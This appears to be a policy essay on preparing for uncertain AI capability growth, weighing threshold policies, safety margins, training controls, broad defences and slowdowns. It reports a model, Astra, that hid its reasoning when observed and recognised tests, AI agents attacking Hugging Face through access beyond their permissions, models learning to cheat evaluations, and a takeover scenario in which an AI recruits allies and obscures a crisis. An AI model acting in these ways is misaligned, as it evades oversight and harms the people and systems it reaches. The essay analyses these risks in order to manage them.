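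The law has moved towards requiring such policies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A company can write and change its own policy, but it must follow the version in force and must not mislead people about whether it does, so SB 53 does little to strengthen a weak threshold. The Hugging Face attack also falls well short of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, although it revealed a great deal about the danger.

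In the European Union, companies can show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models by following a Code of Practice. Companies that follow it must define measurable tiers for each major risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. If a model passes the highest tier, the company must therefore define another. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far.

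A duty to forecast can make a company compare its forecast with the time its safeguards need. The forecast may still be inaccurate, and the biology surveys show how wrong careful experts can be. Suppose a company expects to reach the next tier in 12 to 24 months and needs 18 months to prepare. If the model arrives in 18 months, the safeguards would be just ready, but if it arrives in 12, they would be six months late. The company should therefore start at once and plan what to hold back if the model comes early. OpenAI's warning of November 2025, that models would cross High "in the near future", was correct but too vague for this calculation.

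## Which preparations suit which view?

A company or government facing an uncertain forecast can start preparing early, wait for a failed test, restrict what models learn, strengthen defences that work against many dangers, or slow AI development until protection catches up. Each strategy depends on an assumption about how capabilities arrive.

| Strategy | View it relies on | Main cost | If that view is wrong |
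|---|---|---|---|
| Act when a model fails a safety test | Progress is planned, so developers know what to test for | Little at first, then a sudden delay | An untested ability arrives with no protection in place |
| Act earlier, with a safety margin | Overall progress is predictable | False alarms and blocked legitimate work | A jump uses up the margin, or the danger lies in another skill |
| Control what models train on | Progress is planned | Lost useful skills, and inspectors inside companies | The ability comes from training that the rules allow |
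| Build broad defences | Capabilities emerge, so nobody can list the dangers | Steady spending by many institutions | Narrow protection would have been cheaper |
| Slow development | Capabilities emerge, or arrive faster than protection | Delayed benefits and a smaller lead over rivals | Society waits longer for little extra safety |

Most advocates combine several of these, but money and political attention are limited, so the order matters.

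### Waiting for a failed test

Most threshold policies follow the first strategy, which avoids spending on protection before there is evidence of danger. Some of the best support for having waited comes from Amodei (2026), who now wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or do much deceiving or hacking. Studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Protection designed that early might well have been poor, since nobody had a realistic model to test it on.

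In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) uses OpenAI's release of Astra to argue that this strategy is unreliable. About half the time, the model recognised that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. By her account, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. She adds that OpenAI has stated in its framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection.

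Companies treated unclear biology results in 2025 as a reason to add safeguards. But an unclear result can also lead to a release, and competition makes a release more likely.

### A year too early or a year too late

Anthropic left a safety margin with its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. The right size for such a margin depends on how bad it would be to act too early or too late, and how likely each is.

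In a hypothetical example, a government can start protecting hospital computers now or in a year, and the work takes a year. A dangerous capability will arrive in either one year or two. If the government starts now and the capability takes two years, the protection is ready a year early, which wastes £200 million on upkeep and disruption. If the government waits and the capability takes one year, the hospitals are unprotected for a year. A serious attack in that year has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would do £20 billion of damage, so the expected loss is £2 billion.

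Call the probability of early arrival *p*, the cost of being too early *C* and the expected loss from being too late *L*. Starting now costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and waiting costs *pL*. Starting now is cheaper if

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

In this example, starting now and waiting cost the same on average if the probability of early arrival is 200 ÷ 2,200, or about 9 per cent. At 5 per cent, starting now costs £190 million on average and waiting costs £100 million. At 20 per cent, starting now costs £160 million and waiting costs £400 million. Early preparation can therefore be sensible even if the government thinks early arrival is unlikely.

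The £20 billion estimate is based on the hospitals recovering and on protection limiting the damage from then on. Later protection could not undo permanent harm. Suppose permanent harm came to £1 trillion, making the expected loss £100 billion. The table shows the probability of early arrival above which acting now pays, for the hospital programme and for a much more expensive measure, slowing a whole industry for a year. These thresholds hold only if each measure would prevent the loss.

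| Cost of acting a year too early | Repairable harm | Permanent harm |
|---|---|---|
| £200 million (hospital programme) | 9% | 0.2% |
| £20 billion (slower industry) | 91% | 17% |

Someone who expects only repairable harm can consistently support the hospital programme and oppose the slowdown, because the case for slowing a whole industry depends largely on the possibility of permanent harm. But if the assumed loss is large enough, the formula justifies almost any precaution, even when the probability is a guess. A precaution can also do permanent harm, for example if patients die waiting for a treatment it delayed.

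Early action may also protect against the wrong danger. If the hospital programme has only a 30 per cent chance of suiting the danger that arrives, and otherwise wastes the same £200 million, it is worth funding only when the probability of early arrival is above 30 per cent. A broader programme that costs twice as much but has an 80 per cent chance of suiting the danger is worth funding when that probability is above 21 per cent. When governments know little about which danger is coming, paying more for wider protection can be the better choice.

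### Anticipating several futures

These calculations need a probability, and forecasters have often been badly wrong about AI. Simon Blanchette and Emmanuelle Vaast, management researchers at McGill University, recommend a way to prepare without settling on one forecast. In a September 2026 article, republished by Down To Earth, they distinguish predicting what will happen from anticipating, which means considering several possible futures, including unlikely ones with serious effects, when deciding what to do now. People do this when they buy insurance without knowing whether their house will flood.

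For an AI agent, Blanchette and Vaast would have a team write down what it assumes the agent can reach and change, and what would show that an assumption had failed. The team then asks what the agent could do with access it was never meant to have, and what that would make possible in turn. Asking these questions before the Hugging Face attack might have revealed the route the agents took. Teams can turn the answers into tests by deliberately breaking an assumption. Teams don't need to predict when the danger will arrive, but someone has to raise an unwelcome scenario in a meeting when doing so will delay a release.

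Blanchette and Vaast report that in 24 crisis simulations, teams that systematically anticipated what might happen made more relevant decisions than teams that reacted. This suggests that people can learn to anticipate, though a simulated crisis is easier to prepare for than a new kind of AI behaviour.

The insurance comparison is only partly right. A household does not know whether its house will flood, but the insurer sets the price from records of many floods. A team that has imagined a thousand failures still has to choose which to test, and for that it needs rough estimates of how likely and how harmful each one is. Anticipation mainly helps by identifying more dangers to consider, which is useful if capabilities emerge in ways nobody planned.

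### Controlling what models learn

If developers choose which skills improve, they can prevent a dangerous skill by leaving it out of training. The data-filtering experiment in biology is the best evidence for this strategy. Outsiders would have to see the training to know whether a company was following it.

Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would help with that. Each leading company would give a team from an outside organisation such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. The evaluators would report incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models.

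Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

The strategy works badly if dangerous abilities are side effects. If Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is right, a ban on training for cyberattacks would have changed little. To prevent the ability, the company would have had to give up much of the coding skill that its customers pay for. Correcting bad behaviour in training is also unreliable. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that current methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

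### Defences against many dangers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for broad defences in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, it has to be turned into useful products, and organisations have to change how they work. These later steps are slow, so in their view a sudden gain in capability does not lead to an equally sudden change in the world.

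"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means limiting harm and recovering from it whatever its source. One of its examples is phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a dangerous file. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request usually doesn't show whether they are a marketer or a criminal. Email filters and web browsers can block the attack later, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

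Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because such restrictions are hard to enforce and would leave everyone exposed to failures in the same few systems. To keep AI systems under control, they favour familiar engineering methods such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving a program only the permissions it needs.

In a follow-up to "AI as Normal Technology" later in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stressed that "normal" does not mean predictable. They also wrote an article with some of the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, who are much more alarmed about AI. The two groups agreed that transparency and auditing help, that governments should be able to track the industry, and that an AI system able to do almost everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

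Slow adoption gives little protection when AI agents cause harm directly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need any organisation to adopt them first. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that limited permissions and better monitoring, which they had recommended, might have stopped the attack. But those measures must be in place before the agents run, and many institutions would have to pay for defences that partly benefit others.

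A defence designed for one danger sometimes helps against another. In December 2026, US agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz cautioned that the situation was still unclear but took the episode as a reminder that AI will gain capabilities nobody had considered. Organisations that had already switched because of quantum computers had less to do.

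Broad defences also need little diplomacy. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before* sets out three levels of action that Irving, an AI safety researcher, wants governments to take. The first is investment in defences against biological attacks, cyberattacks and AI persuasion, which one country can make alone. The second is temporary pauses near especially dangerous training runs, so that companies can move resources to safety work. The third is longer slowdowns, which would need international agreement.

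### Amodei's case for a slower pace

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, and he thinks this is mainly because AI now helps build its successors. He also worries that more capable agents could repeat the Hugging Face attack. He writes that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents might take control of computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

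An Anthropic co-founder thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are finally useful to study. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the time for research into how models work, more testing and more careful operations, among other things.

Embedded evaluators are the first of Amodei's three steps. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it can be verified. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, and speed limits to prevent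 full recursive self-improvement.

Amodei opposes stopping altogether. He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, does not want to lose its benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or how Anthropic would notice if he were wrong.

The pace of AI progress is also hard to measure. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he prefers "pacing" to "pause". OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its pretrained models, which is the exponential of their average loss. A limit on perplexity would cover broad progress in pretraining but miss gains from post-training.

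Critics also question the companies' motives. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, sees the calls for government help as requests for protection from competition, since any company can slow down by itself. Amodei answers that the companies need at least a waiver from competition law, because regulators could treat a joint slowdown as collusion.

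Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recounts how the 1975 Asilomar conference did much to keep early DNA research from getting ahead of knowledge about its risks. But pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. As commercial rivals, AI companies today are in a position more like Boeing's than the DNA researchers'.

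### Christiano's case for brakes

Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the danger is closer. In the lectures, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He added that no quantitative model supports such a number, so it is an informed opinion. He proposes measures including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

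Paul Christiano thinks the world should probably slow down now because it isn't yet equipped to slow down safely later. In remarks quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he explains that even if a company held back a dangerous model, someone might steal it or the methods behind it. The company would then face a rival with the same model and perhaps less caution. Christiano also doubts that companies' risk assessments are good enough to notice trouble in time. He therefore wants better security, governance and risk management before AI gets much more powerful.

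*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls a related idea "building the brakes", which means developing the ability to slow down if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. This requires less sacrifice than a long slowdown and makes sense under all three views of progress. But the ability to slow down helps only if people use it in time. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that a powerful AI system could recruit human allies and obscure who was causing a crisis. People might then see an attempted shutdown as a government abusing its power. Anyone who takes that scenario seriously has a reason to slow down before a crisis.

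### If 2027 passes quietly

Warnings that do not come true can make people ignore later ones. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed a letter calling for a six-month pause, which never happened. He again endorsed slowing down in 2026.

In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz expects some people to dismiss all concern about AI safety if nothing terrible happens in 2027. He thinks forecasters should lose a little credibility in that case, as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have if Donald Trump had lost in 2016. Silver had given Trump a real chance when others thought Hillary Clinton was 99 per cent certain to win.

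A calculation supports him. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year at 10 per cent, another puts it at 1 per cent, and a minister thinks each is equally likely to be right. After a year without a catastrophe, the minister should still give the first expert a 48 per cent chance of being right. After five such years, with the same forecasts each year, the figure would be 38 per cent. Politicians may lose confidence in the first expert much faster than that, so forecasters have good reason to state their probabilities clearly from the start.

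### A plateau followed by a rush

Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, warns that a temporary halt in progress could be dangerous. Progress might halt because investors lose patience or because current methods stop working well. Past warnings would then look false, support for safety rules would weaken, and companies would press governments to remove rules they blamed for the slowdown.

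Computing power would keep getting cheaper during a plateau. If its price halved every two years, developers could buy four times as much for the same money after four years. Progress could then resume very quickly. More people would depend on AI by then, so faults in new models would do more damage. A new method might also bring dangers that existing safeguards do not address.

Leicht's main remedy is to give governments the staff, expertise and access to follow the field through quiet periods as well as busy ones. He proposed this in August 2024, and progress has since accelerated. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano sees no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years. But the remedy is useful whether or not progress plateaus.

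If governments deliberately slowed AI progress by limiting training, but companies kept buying chips, lifting the limits could cause a similar rush. Any speed limits would therefore have to stay in force for a while after the slowdown.

### Could slowing leave defenders behind?

Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train smarter models is defence against other AI, and Christiano accepts that not using AI when others do carries risks. Suppose the leading companies are seven months ahead of the best open models and use that lead to help defenders find software flaws. If they stop improving their models for six months and everyone else continues, the lead shrinks to one month.

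Defenders would still have existing models even if frontier development slowed. Rodriguez points out that people could keep finding new uses for them, and Irving notes that their adoption is far from complete. If software makers already have thousands of unrepaired flaws, they may benefit more from six months to repair them than from a model that finds more flaws. Existing models and more repair time would not be enough against a rival with a much stronger model, which is why Amodei would combine a slowdown with limits on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against model theft.
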